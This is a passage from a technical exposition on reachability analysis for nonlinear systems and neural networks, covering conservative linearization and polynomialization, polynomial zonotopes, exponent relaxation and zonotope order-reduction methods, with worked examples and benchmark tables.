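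This interval alone is not a sound enclosure. The real trajectory that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.4373, slightly below the lower end.

The check starts with a guess of zero, and each later guess is the previous computed bound enlarged by 10%. All states in this example increase, so the tube runs from 0.4 to the highest end state.

| Round | Guess for $\lvert e\rvert$ | Tube under the guess | Remainder over the tube | Result |
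|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | [0.4, 0.6496] | 0.0172 | enlarge |
| 2 | 0.0189 | [0.4, 0.6515] | 0.0177 | accept |

The remainder in each row is half the largest second derivative (about 1.54 in magnitude) times the square of the largest distance from 0.5. With the accepted bound of 0.0177, the error can shift the end state by up to 0.0018. The new zonotope has centre 0.5437 and generators 0.1059 and 0.0018, so it covers $[0.4359,\,0.6514]$. The exact reachable set is $[0.4373,\,0.6484]$, so the enclosure is about 2% too wide after one step.

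How much of this comes from the remainder bound? The real states stay within $[0.4,\,0.65]$ during the step, and over that range the bound is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.54 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.017$$

The largest actual size of the error in the range is 0.0168, at the upper end, so the bound on its size is nearly tight. The second derivative $-4\tanh(x)(1 - \tanh^2(x))$ is negative for every positive $x$, so the linear model always overestimates the rate of change and $e$ is never positive. The symmetric box from $-\hat{L}$ to $\hat{L}$ therefore includes positive errors that cannot occur. Using an error set from −0.0172 to 0 instead leaves the upper end at 0.6496 and reduces the excess width to about 1.2%.

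Moving the expansion point half a step ahead, as Althoff and colleagues recommend, also helps. It puts the point at 0.5212, within 0.129 of every state in $[0.4,\,0.65]$, and reduces the remainder from 0.017 to 0.013.

### Why the circular check is sound

The algorithm guesses an error set, computes a tube from that guess, and then bounds the error over the tube. Kochdumper and Althoff state that the tube and the computed error set are both valid enclosures if the computed error set fits inside the guess.

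Let $T$ be the tube under the accepted guess $\bar{L}$. Consider a modified system that follows the original dynamics but replaces any coordinate of the error $e$ that would fall outside $\bar{L}$ with the nearest value inside $\bar{L}$. Both systems start from the same state.

The modified system's error always stays in $\bar{L}$, so $T$ contains its trajectory. Everywhere in $T$, the unclipped error lies in $L$, which is contained in $\bar{L}$, so clipping has no effect along this trajectory. The modified trajectory therefore also satisfies the original equation. Since each starting state has only one trajectory, the original system follows this same trajectory and stays in $T$.

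For the argument to hold, the tube in step 5 must cover errors that vary with time, since $e$ changes as the state moves. $T$ must also cover the whole interval from 0 to $r$. A tool that bounded the remainder only over the set at time $r$ could miss a larger error earlier in the step.

Once the tool has accepted the tube, it can discard the guess. Every real state lies in $T$, so every real error lies in the smaller set $L$, and step 8 can use $L$ to compute the end set. An overly large guess therefore loosens the end set only slightly. In the scalar example, raising the guess from 0.0189 to 0.1 raises the bound only from 0.0177 to 0.0197.

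### When no guess fits

A guess may be rejected only because it was too small, so a rejection doesn't show that anything is wrong with the system. But a larger guess widens the tube, which increases the remainder, and the remainder can keep outgrowing the guess.

With one state variable, one can work out when this happens. Let $\rho$ be the largest distance between $x^*$ and the tube without error, $M$ a bound on the second derivative, and $\varphi$ the largest effect that an error of size 1 can have during the step, which is close to $r$ for short steps. A guess $\ell$ passes if

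$$\tfrac{1}{2}M(\rho + \varphi\ell)^2 \le \ell$$

and some $\ell$ satisfies this only if $2M\rho\varphi \le 1$. In the worked step the left side is about 0.05, so the check passes easily. For a tube that reaches a distance of 2 from the expansion point, with the same $M$, $\varphi$ would have to be below about 0.16. A shorter time step can always restore the condition, because $\varphi$ tends to zero with the step while $\rho$ tends to the half-width of the starting set.

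In the 2008 algorithm by Althoff and colleagues, the user sets a vector $\theta$ that limits how fast the error may push the set outwards, so during one step of length $r$ its effect must stay in a box of half-widths $\theta r$. The algorithm converts this limit into a largest permitted error. If the remainder exceeds it, the algorithm splits the set and tries again with the halves. The algorithm in the CORA tutorial splits the set only after several enlargements have failed.

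The conversion in the 2008 paper has a small gap. It sets the permitted error to

$$\bar{L} = \big|(e^{Ar} - I)^{-1}A\big|\,\theta r$$

with absolute values taken entry by entry. For a single state variable this is exact. With several variables, the formula gives the bounding box of a slanted set, and errors in the corners of that box can push the state beyond the limit. For the rotation $x' = y$, $y' = -x$ with a step of 0.1 and equal limits in both coordinates, the overshoot can be about 10%. The tube used to bound the remainder can then be slightly too small, and the soundness argument no longer applies. The guess-and-enlarge version avoids the problem because it computes the tube directly from the guessed error set.

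In early experiments, Althoff and colleagues showed that the method could handle more than a few state variables by applying it to a chain of water tanks, where each tank's outflow depends on the square root of its level. With 100 time steps in MATLAB, the computation took 18.1 seconds for 6 tanks and 704 seconds for 30, so five times as many variables took about 39 times as long. For the Van der Pol oscillator, whose trajectories settle into a repeating loop, the computation took 76 seconds with splitting, and the reachable set after one loop lay inside the starting set. Apart from the controlled inflow, each tank's equation involves only one or two levels, while every output of a trained network usually depends on every state variable. In this respect the tanks are easier than a typical network of the same dimension. Althoff and colleagues also warn that the implementation may get stuck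 on highly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

Later tools still offer the method. The CORA tutorial uses it for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose starting positions and velocities are uncertain by 0.4 in each direction. By default, the Python implementation documented in *ASB2008CDC* uses four Taylor terms for the matrix exponential and second derivatives for the remainder.

### The remainder and the width of the set

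The distance $\gamma$ appears twice in the formula $\frac{1}{2}\gamma^T\max|H_i|\,\gamma$. Halving $\gamma$ in every coordinate therefore divides the bound by four, or by slightly more if the second derivatives are also smaller in the smaller region. In the scalar example, with the expansion point fixed at 0.5:

| Range of the states | Largest distance from 0.5 | Largest second derivative (size) | Remainder |
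|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.65] | 0.15 | 1.54 | 0.0173 |
| [0.45, 0.575] | 0.075 | 1.52 | 0.0043 |
| [0.475, 0.5375] | 0.0375 | 1.49 | 0.0010 |

Doubling the range quadruples the remainder as long as the second derivative stays about the same size. The bound on the remainder also grows with the square of the number of coordinates $n$. If every half-width is $w$ and every second derivative is at most $M$ in magnitude, the bound is $\frac{1}{2}Mn^2w^2$, because $H_i$ has $n^2$ entries.

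The remainder depends on the width of the tube, which includes the distance the states travel during the step. Halving the starting set to $[0.45,\,0.55]$ while keeping the step at 0.1 reduces the remainder to about 0.0071 rather than 0.0043, because the states still drift upwards by almost 0.05. Halving the time step as well reduces it to about 0.0040.

As the time step shrinks to zero, the remainder falls only to 0.0076, because the tube still contains the starting set $[0.4,\,0.6]$, whose ends are 0.1 from the expansion point. Each shorter step adds less excess because the error acts for less time, but covering the same time horizon takes more steps. To reduce the remainder further, a tool must either split the set or keep the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion, whose image a zonotope cannot represent exactly.

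## What does a polynomial zonotope add?

A zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, but a nonlinear flow generally preserves neither property. For example, as $x$ runs from −1 to 1, the points $(x, x^2)$ trace an arc of a parabola, which has no area and no centre of symmetry, while its bounding box has area 2. A polynomial zonotope can represent the arc exactly because its factors may appear as powers and products. One factor $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 gives the horizontal coordinate, and $\alpha^2$ gives the vertical one.

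### Building a curved set from its matrices

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013, and Kochdumper and Althoff gave them a more compact, sparse form in 2019. With the centre $c$ written separately, the definition is

$$PZ = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{p}\alpha_k^{E_{k,i}}\Big)G_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j\,G_{I,j} \;:\; -1\le\alpha_k,\beta_j\le 1 \Big\}$$

The columns $G_i$ are the dependent generators. Column $i$ of the exponent matrix $E$ lists the powers of $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_p$ in the monomial that multiplies $G_i$. The $\alpha_k$ are called dependent factors because changing one can affect several terms. Each independent generator $G_{I,j}$ has a factor $\beta_j$ that appears in no other term, as in an ordinary zonotope. The order of the set is $(h+q)/n$.

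Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the definition in the plane with

$$c=\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&2\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G_I=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The third column of $E$ holds the powers 3 and 1, so the third generator comes with $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$. Written out, the points of the set are

$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_2+\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^3\alpha_2+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\beta_1$$

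If we leave out $\beta_1$ and fix $\alpha_1$, the point moves along a straight segment as $\alpha_2$ varies. At $\alpha_1=-1$ the segment is horizontal and runs from $(1,4)$ to $(3,4)$. At $\alpha_1=0$ it runs from $(3,2)$ to $(5,6)$, and at $\alpha_1=1$ from $(3,0)$ to $(9,8)$. The set is the region that this segment sweeps out as $\alpha_1$ increases and the segment moves right, turns and changes length. The independent generator then widens the region by 1 on the left and on the right.

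The result is not convex. It contains $(4,6)$ and $(8,8)$ but not their midpoint $(6,7)$, because the smallest horizontal coordinate in the set at height 7 is about 6.59.

### Why shared factors matter

Let $x$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, written as $0.5+0.1\alpha_1$. If a tool computes $x-x$ and keeps the factor, the result is

$$(0.5+0.1\alpha_1)-(0.5+0.1\alpha_1)=0$$

A Minkowski sum treats the two occurrences as separate sets, so the second one gets a new factor. The result is $0.1\alpha_1-0.1\alpha_2$, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 because of the same dependency problem as in interval arithmetic.

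Kochdumper and Althoff therefore give every dependent factor an integer identifier. To add two sets that came from the same starting set, a tool matches the identifiers, places the generators side by side and merges terms with the same exponents. Kochdumper and Althoff call this exact addition. A Minkowski sum is still the right choice when the two sets are independent, for example when one is a reachable set and the other an error bound.

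Affine arithmetic, a close relative of zonotopes, already tracks linear factors, so it also gets $x-x=0$. Polynomial zonotopes differ in how they handle products. Suppose a calculation gives $0.368\,\alpha_1+0.632\,\alpha_1^2$. A zonotope cannot represent $\alpha_1^2$, so the tool must replace it with $0.5+0.5\,\alpha_2$, where $\alpha_2$ is a new factor, and the range becomes $[-0.368,\,1]$. A polynomial zonotope keeps $\alpha_1$ in both terms, which gives the range $[-0.054,\,1]$. The looser lower bound would require $\alpha_1=-1$ and $\alpha_1^2=0$ at the same time.

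The factors also record which starting state leads to which end state. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) uses this to find the states reachable from part of the starting set. If $0.5+0.1\alpha_1$ describes the starting states, those between 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to $\alpha_1$ between 0 and 1. Restricting $\alpha_1$ to that range in the final set gives an enclosure of the states reachable from this half almost instantly, without a second reachability computation. The paper applies the idea to searching for unsafe trajectories, optimizing over reachable sets and constructing safe manoeuvres.

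### Which operations are exact?

A linear map multiplies the centre and all generators by the matrix and leaves the exponents unchanged, so it is exact. Both kinds of sum are also exact if the tool picks the one that matches how the sets are related.

Zonotopes lack the quadratic map, which takes every state $s$ in the set to a vector whose $i$-th entry is $s^TQ_is$, for given matrices $Q_i$. Multiplying two terms adds their exponents, so the product of an $\alpha_1$ term and an $\alpha_1^2\alpha_2$ term is an $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ term. If the set has no independent generators, the image is also a polynomial zonotope and the map is exact. Repeating the map gives higher powers, so every polynomial map is exact under the same condition. When independent generators are present, Kochdumper and Althoff enclose all products that involve them in a zonotope, which is faster but can include points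 outside the true image.

The table shows how their worst-case computation grows with the dimension $n$. These rates hold when the numbers of generators and factors stay proportional to $n$, which order reduction enforces.

| Operation | Exact? | Growth with $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to $m$ coordinates | yes | $mn^2$ |
| Minkowski sum of two polynomial zonotopes | yes | $n$ |
| Exact addition | yes | $n^2\log n$ |
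| Quadratic map to $m$ coordinates | without independent generators | $n^3\log n+n^3m$ |
| Convex hull | without independent generators | $n^2$ |
| Enclosure by a zonotope | no | $n^2$ |
| Enclosure by a polytope | no | $2^{n^2}$ |

Sparse storage accounts for part of this efficiency. The 2013 version reserved a generator for every possible product up to a fixed degree. With 20 factors, that is 230 dependent generators at degree 2 and about 30 million at degree 10, most of them zero in a typical set. The sparse version stores only the products that occur and doesn't need a degree limit set in advance. For a quadratic map, the 2013 version's computation grows with $n^4m$.

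### Zonotopes, polytopes and Taylor models as special cases

A polynomial zonotope whose exponent matrix is the identity is an ordinary zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that every bounded polytope is a polynomial zonotope as well. They treat each corner as a set with a single point and take convex hulls, each of which introduces one more factor. The triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which is not a zonotope, can be written as

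$$\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1+\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_2+\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

Setting $\alpha_1=-1$ gives the origin for every $\alpha_2$, and $\alpha_1=1$ gives the opposite side.

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the error. If the initial states form a box, each initial coordinate equals a midpoint plus a half-width times a factor between −1 and 1. Substituting these expressions into the polynomial gives the dependent part of a polynomial zonotope, and the error interval becomes one independent generator per coordinate. A polynomial zonotope can also be converted to a Taylor model by renaming its independent factors as extra variables of the polynomial. Althoff concludes that Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can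 represent exactly the same sets.

Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes behave differently in a computation, though. The error part of a Taylor model is a box, so when the flow rotates it, it must grow to remain a box. The independent generators of a polynomial zonotope form a zonotope, whose image under a linear map can be computed exactly. Althoff also notes that keeping the independent generators separate makes it easier to enclose the polynomial zonotope in a zonotope and to reduce its order.

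### Keeping the quadratic term

Conservative linearization puts the whole quadratic term into the error set, so Althoff and colleagues must split wide sets. Conservative polynomialization, the subject of Althoff's 2013 paper, keeps the quadratic term in the reachable set and bounds only the third-order remainder. This requires a set representation that can curve, because the quadratic term bends the reachable set.

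Let $z=x-x^*$ be the distance from the expansion point. For coordinate $i$, the dynamics are

$$z_i'=f_i(x^*)+(Az)_i+\tfrac12 z^TH_iz+e_i$$

where $H_i$ now holds the second derivatives at $x^*$ itself and $e_i$ is the third-order remainder. This equation has no closed-form solution in general, so Althoff splits the quadratic term in two. One part is its value at the start of the step, which the algorithm holds fixed until the end of the step. The other part is the change that occurs as the state moves. Only the change joins $e$ in the error set.

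With the quadratic value held fixed, the system is linear with a constant input, and its solution after a step of length $r$ is

$$z(r)=e^{Ar}z(0)+\Gamma\big(f(x^*)+\tfrac12\,z(0)^THz(0)\big)+(\text{effect of the errors}),\qquad \Gamma=\int_0^r e^{As}\,ds$$

Here $z^THz$ is the vector with entries $z^TH_iz$, which the quadratic map computes. The first two terms come from the same starting set, so the tool combines them by exact addition. The errors may vary independently during the step, so the tool adds their effect as a zonotope. It finds the error set with the same guess-and-enlarge loop as conservative linearization.

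The enclosure may not be sound without the allowance for the changing quadratic term. The expression $0.368\,\alpha_1+0.632\,\alpha_1^2$ comes from Kochdumper and Althoff's example $x'=-x+x^2$, with starting states from −1 to 1 and a step of 1. It contains only the linear term and the fixed quadratic term, and its range is $[-0.054,\,1]$. The true trajectory from −1 ends outside that range, at about −0.225, so the tool must add the error set to make the enclosure sound.

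### The scalar example with a second-order step

Return to $x'=-x+2\tanh(x)$ with $x(0)\in[0.4,\,0.6]$, a step of 0.1 and expansion point 0.5. The expansion now has one more term:

$$z'=0.4242+0.5729\,z-0.7269\,z^2+e$$

The third derivative of $f$ is $-4(1-\tanh^2x)(1-3\tanh^2x)$. Over $[0.4,\,0.65]$ its largest magnitude is 1.94, at $x=0.4$, so

$$|e|\le\tfrac16\times1.94\times0.15^3\approx0.0011$$

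The first-order remainder over the same range was 0.017, about sixteen times as large.

Write the starting states as $z(0)=0.1\alpha$. The fixed quadratic value is then $-0.00727\,\alpha^2$, and the solution without errors is

$$x(0.1)=0.5437+0.1059\,\alpha-0.00075\,\alpha^2$$

The new term is small, but it has the right sign. It lowers both ends of the set relative to the middle, which reflects the negative second derivative of $f$.

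The change of the quadratic term during the step still needs a bound. No state moves by more than 0.0493, because the rate of change never exceeds 0.493 for states up to 0.65. Since $|z(0)|\le0.1$, the term changes by at most

$$0.7269\times(2\times0.1\times0.0493+0.0493^2)\approx0.0089$$

The total error is therefore at most 0.0100, and its effect at the end of the step is at most 0.0010. The enclosure is $[0.4360,\,0.6498]$, about 1.3% wider than the exact reachable set, compared with about 2% for conservative linearization.

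Given that the third-order remainder is so small, this improvement is modest. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the change of the quadratic term, and a smaller time step reduces that:

| Time step | First-order remainder | Change of the quadratic term | Third-order remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0173 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| towards 0 | 0.0076 | 0 | 0.0003 |

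As the step shrinks to zero, the error of conservative polynomialization falls to about 0.0003, compared with 0.0076 for conservative linearization. Halving the width of the starting set would reduce that 0.0003 limit to about an eighth, or somewhat less here because the largest third derivative also shrinks.

For the two-layer network $f(x)=W_2\tanh(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, the remainder has the same form as before with a cube in place of the square:

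$$e_i=\tfrac16\sum_k(W_2)_{ik}\,\tanh'''\big(h_k(\xi)\big)\,\big(w_k\cdot(x-x^*)\big)^3$$

The third derivative of tanh lies between −2 and 2/3, so the network's third derivatives are bounded too. A tool that ignores this structure has to bound up to $n^3$ third derivatives separately for each coordinate. In one of Althoff's examples, a biological model with nine state variables, interval arithmetic for the third-order remainder took 1,121 of the 1,180 seconds. Althoff attributes much of this time to a MATLAB toolbox that is slow outside matrix operations, and expects compiled code to be far faster.

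### How the number of terms grows

After one step of the scalar example, the expression for the set contains $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$. The next step squares that expression and produces powers up to $\alpha^4$. The degree can double at every step, so it could reach 1,024 after ten steps. The number of terms also grows, because squaring an expression with $h$ dependent terms produces up to $h(h+1)/2$ distinct pairwise products, or 5,050 for $h=100$.

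Order reduction keeps the list short. Kochdumper and Althoff pick the shortest generators, enclose their terms in a box and add the sides of the box as independent generators. Their algorithm has no separate limit on the exponents, but terms with high powers usually have short generators, so order reduction tends to remove them. The suggested defaults are an order of 50 and at most 50 dependent factors.

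The 2013 paper reduces the order differently, by removing an independent generator and lengthening some of the dependent ones to compensate. As printed, the rule is unsound. For example, the one-dimensional set $\alpha+\alpha^2+0.5\beta$ has a minimum of −0.75. The rule drops $0.5\beta$ and changes $\alpha$ to $1.5\alpha$, but $1.5\alpha+\alpha^2$ never falls below −0.5625. Lengthening a generator would be safe if its factor appeared in no other term, but here $\alpha$ also appears in $\alpha^2$. The sparse version avoids the problem because it encloses the removed terms separately.

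Every reduction moves some of the set from the dependent part to the independent part, and every time step adds independent generators for the errors. These generators loosen the enclosure of the next quadratic map, so without a countermeasure the polynomial zonotope would gradually lose its advantage over an ordinary zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff's algorithm therefore compares the volumes of boxes around the two parts. When the independent part becomes too large relative to the dependent one, the algorithm encloses the independent generators in a parallelepiped with only $n$ generators and gives each of those $n$ a new dependent factor.

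This restructuring makes later quadratic maps more accurate. But the parallelepiped adds over-approximation, so restructuring too often can make the final enclosure looser. The new factors also aren't linked to the starting state, so they cannot restore dependencies that an earlier reduction removed.

### Bounding and intersecting the set

To prove safety, a tool must compare the set with an unsafe region. For a zonotope, the largest value in a given direction is a sum of absolute values. For a polynomial zonotope, it is the maximum of a polynomial over a box, which is NP-hard to find in general, even for quadratic polynomials. Tools compute an upper bound instead. They can use interval arithmetic, Bernstein polynomials (which rewrite a polynomial so that its coefficients bound its values), or a search that repeatedly subdivides the box.

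The option that takes the least computation is to enclose the polynomial zonotope in a zonotope by giving every product of factors its own independent factor. A product with only even powers lies between 0 and 1, so the tool halves that generator and shifts the centre by the same amount. All other products may range from −1 to 1. For the curved set with centre $(4,4)$, the resulting zonotope extends horizontally from −2 to 10, although the set itself extends only from 0 to 10.

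To prove that class $y$ scores higher than class $j$, a tool can first apply the exact linear map $x_y-x_j$ and then compute a lower bound on the single polynomial that results. This keeps the dependencies between the two scores until the bounding step. But if the polynomial has hundreds of terms that partly cancel, the simple zonotope bound may still be too loose to prove the property.

Recursive splitting gives tighter bounds. The tool halves the range of one dependent factor, rewrites the polynomial for each half and repeats until the simple bounds are good enough. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of factors. The tool doesn't have to propagate every piece through time, as it would if it split the set during the reachability computation, but recursive splitting can still take much longer than computing the set.

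### Exponent relaxation

*Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) simplifies the polynomial before enclosing it. Between −1 and 1, $\alpha^4$ and $\alpha^2$ differ by at most 1/4, and higher powers with the same parity often differ by less. Replacing one such power with another introduces only a small error, and terms that then have identical exponents can cancel before their shared factors are lost.

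Their example has centre $(2,2)$ and two generators:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^4+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\3\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^2$$

The horizontal parts nearly cancel, so the true horizontal range is only $[1.75,\,2.25]$. The simple zonotope enclosure treats the two products as independent and gives $[0,\,4]$. Exponent relaxation changes $\alpha_2^4$ to $\alpha_2^2$, adds the generators and covers the gap with an independent generator:

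$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2^2+\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\beta$$

A zonotope around this set has the exact horizontal range, but its vertical range is $[-3.5,\,7.5]$, slightly wider than the true $[-3,\,7]$. The zonotope's area falls from 20 to 5.

For larger sets, Ladner and Althoff build a graph with one node per dependent generator. Edges connect terms whose exponents differ in only one factor, and run from the higher exponent to the lower. Each term keeps only the edge with the smallest error, and the algorithm merges terms along these edges. The user can set a threshold below which exponents stay unchanged. The procedure takes polynomial time, unlike recursive splitting.

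The paper's printed formula for the correction has the wrong sign when all the exponents of the relaxed term are even. Lowering the power from 4 to 2 can then only overestimate the term, so an implementation must shift the centre downwards along the generator, but the formula shifts it upwards. For example, $\alpha^4-\alpha^2$ lies between −0.25 and 0, but the formula gives the range from 0 to 0.25. The example with $\alpha_1\alpha_2^4$ is unaffected because $\alpha_1$ has an odd exponent.

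Ladner and Althoff tested exponent relaxation on ordinary feed-forward networks, not neural ODEs. In one test, they used a single MNIST image and a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. They raised the perturbation radius from 0.05 to 0.075 so that zonotopes could no longer verify the image. All the runs in the table use that image.

| Method | Recursive splitting of the output set | Time | Result |
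|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | no | 0.05 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | no | 0.16 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | 23.22 s | verified |
| Polynomial zonotope with exponent relaxation | no | 0.27 s | verified |

Exponent relaxation was about 86 times faster than splitting here. The run also replaced the network with a smaller one with proven error bounds and refined the approximation of the network three times.

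A broader test used randomly generated networks, with 50 runs for each of twelve configurations. Without splitting, relaxation made the average zonotope and interval enclosures smaller in every configuration. For a ReLU network with ten outputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, it reduced the volume of the interval bounds to 0.0004 of its previous value, equivalent to shrinking the width in each coordinate to slightly less than half.

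Recursive splitting often gave even tighter bounds. For the same network, the relaxed set's interval bounds were nearly twice as wide per coordinate as those from splitting, which made their volume about 800 times as large. The difference was small for several of the sigmoid networks, and relaxation gave the tighter bounds for the largest one.

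## Where does the excess size come from, and how does it grow?

After one step of conservative linearization, the enclosure for $x' = -x + 2\tanh(x)$ was about 2% wider than the exact reachable set. The next step starts from this wider set, so the old excess persists and new excess joins it. There are five sources:

| Source of excess | Settings that reduce it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of the Taylor expansion | Time step, expansion order, splitting | More steps, larger maps, or a number of sets that can double with each round of splitting |
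| Interval bounds on the derivatives | Method for bounding ranges | More work in every round of the guess-and-enlarge loop |
| Enclosure between time points | Time step, number of terms in the matrix exponential | More steps and a few more matrix products |
| Order reduction | Maximum order, reduction method | Longer lists of generators, or more time per reduction |
| Lost dependencies | Number of dependent factors, threshold for restructuring | Larger quadratic maps, and restructuring adds some excess of its own |

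A loose derivative bound enlarges the whole remainder by the same factor. In the earlier tanh example, interval arithmetic made the remainder 27% too large. Shortening the time step barely reduces this percentage, because interval arithmetic overestimates the second derivative by 20% even over the starting set alone, from 0.4 to 0.6.

Excess between time points affects later steps less than excess at the time points does. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff (2021) point out in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* that each step starts from the set at the end of the previous one, not from the set that covers the interval. The margin for curved trajectories therefore doesn't accumulate directly, but it does widen the tube over which the tool bounds the remainder.

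Dependencies disappear when a tool converts a polynomial zonotope to an ordinary one. Kochdumper and Althoff use this set as an example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_2+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1\alpha_2+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^2$$

Its true range is $[-1.5,\,2.5]$ horizontally and $[-1.5,\,3.5]$ vertically, while the enclosing zonotope ranges over $[-2.5,\,2.5]$ and $[-3.5,\,3.5]$. If the tool converts the set only at the end, to check a property, it adds this excess once. Kochdumper and Althoff's algorithm also converts a copy of the set within each time step to bound the change in the quadratic term. This enlarges the error set but leaves the stored polynomial intact. Order reduction is more damaging because it converts part of the stored set, so the excess carries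 into every later step.

### Girard's method on a small zonotope

Take a zonotope centred at the origin with five generators in the plane, so its order is 2.5. The task is to reduce it to order 2, which allows four generators. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (2017), describe the standard method, which Girard introduced in 2005. It gives each generator the score $\|g\|_1 - \|g\|_\infty$, the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest one:

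| Generator | Sum of absolute entries | Largest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Reserve one generator per coordinate for a box. Here that takes two of the four places.
2. Fill the remaining places with the generators that have the highest scores, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,2)$.
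3. Add up the absolute values of the other three, which gives $(2.3,\,0.7)$.
4. Replace those three with the sides of a box, $(2.3,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.7)$.

The result is sound because the box contains everything that the three removed generators could produce. The area rises from 48.0 to 51.6, or by 7.5%. Boxing all five generators would reduce the order to 1 and increase the area by 32%. (In step 2, Kopetzki and colleagues print a formula that uses the order of the original zonotope to decide how many generators to keep. It has to be the target order, since otherwise the number of generators would never fall.)

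The score is low for generators that lie close to an axis, because boxing them adds little area. The generator $(2,0)$ is longer than $(1,1)$, but it points along an axis, so boxing it adds no area. Sorting by length, a variant that Kopetzki and colleagues also mention, would keep $(2,0)$ and box $(1,1)$, which would increase the area by 16%.

Girard's method leaves the bounding box unchanged, at ±4.3 and ±3.7 in this example. All the excess lies in the corners between the axes, so it doesn't show up in the range of either coordinate. But if the next step rotates the set by 45 degrees, those corners move onto the axes and the order reduction reintroduces the wrapping effect, making one of the two ranges 7% wider than it would have been without the reduction.

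### How do other reduction methods compare?

Several alternatives align the box with the zonotope. They apply the inverse of a chosen matrix so that the zonotope is closer to an axis-aligned box, enclose the result in a box, and transform that box back. The methods differ in how they choose the matrix. Exhaustive search tries combinations of the zonotope's own generators, principal component analysis (PCA) uses the main directions along which the generators spread, and line clustering groups generators that point in similar directions. Direct optimization skips the transformation and searches for the smallest-volume parallelepiped containing the zonotope.

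Kopetzki and colleagues tested these methods on 100 random zonotopes for each combination of dimension and order, always reducing to order 1. They measured the ratio of the new volume to the old and took its $n$-th root, which gives an average widening per coordinate:

| Method | Mean widening, 3 dimensions, order 2 | Mean widening, 6 dimensions, order 6 | Time in 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
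| Girard's box | 1.647 | 1.666 | under 0.0005 s |
| PCA | 1.374 | 1.586 | 0.001 s |
| Line clustering | 1.302 | 2.472 | 0.18 s |
| Exhaustive search, longest generators only | 1.099 | 1.487 | 0.87 s |
| Exhaustive search, all generators | 1.099 | 1.446 | 556 s |
| Direct optimization | 1.122 | 1.389 | 3.4 s |

In six dimensions, a widening of 1.666 per coordinate multiplies the volume by about 21, while the 1.389 from direct optimization multiplies it by about 7. Line clustering was erratic, with a worst-case widening of 21.8 in six dimensions.

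The methods that gave the tightest sets are too slow for frequent use. A reachability computation may reduce the order after every time step, and 1,000 reductions at 3.4 seconds each would take almost an hour. In 20 or more dimensions, Kopetzki and colleagues found only PCA and Girard's box feasible. In 60 dimensions, PCA took at most 0.006 seconds. Its sets were on average 7.6% narrower per coordinate than Girard's for zonotopes of order 10 and 2.4% narrower for order 30.

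PCA's advantage shrinks as the order grows because Kopetzki and colleagues drew the generators' directions uniformly at random. A zonotope with many such generators is nearly round, so it has no main direction for PCA to find. In 15 dimensions, PCA's enclosure was 7% narrower than Girard's box at order 5 and only 0.1% narrower at order 300. A flow that stretches some directions and compresses others produces elongated sets, for which PCA may do better than it did in these tests. The tests also reduced zonotopes to order 1, a larger reduction than most tools make at each step. Kochdumper and Althoff use Girard's method for the routine reductions and combine it with PCA for the less frequent restructuring.

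All these methods enlarge the set, as a safety proof requires. Kopetzki and colleagues left open whether one could modify them to produce a set inside the original. *Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2025) addresses this question for applications that need inner approximations.

### An illustrative model of the feedback

The remainder depends on the width of the set, and the width depends on earlier remainders. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, captures this loop for one state variable. Let $r$ be the half-width of the enclosure, $\mu$ the rate at which the linear part of the dynamics stretches it, and $M$ a bound on the second derivative. With very short time steps,

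$$r' = \mu r + \frac{M}{2}r^2$$

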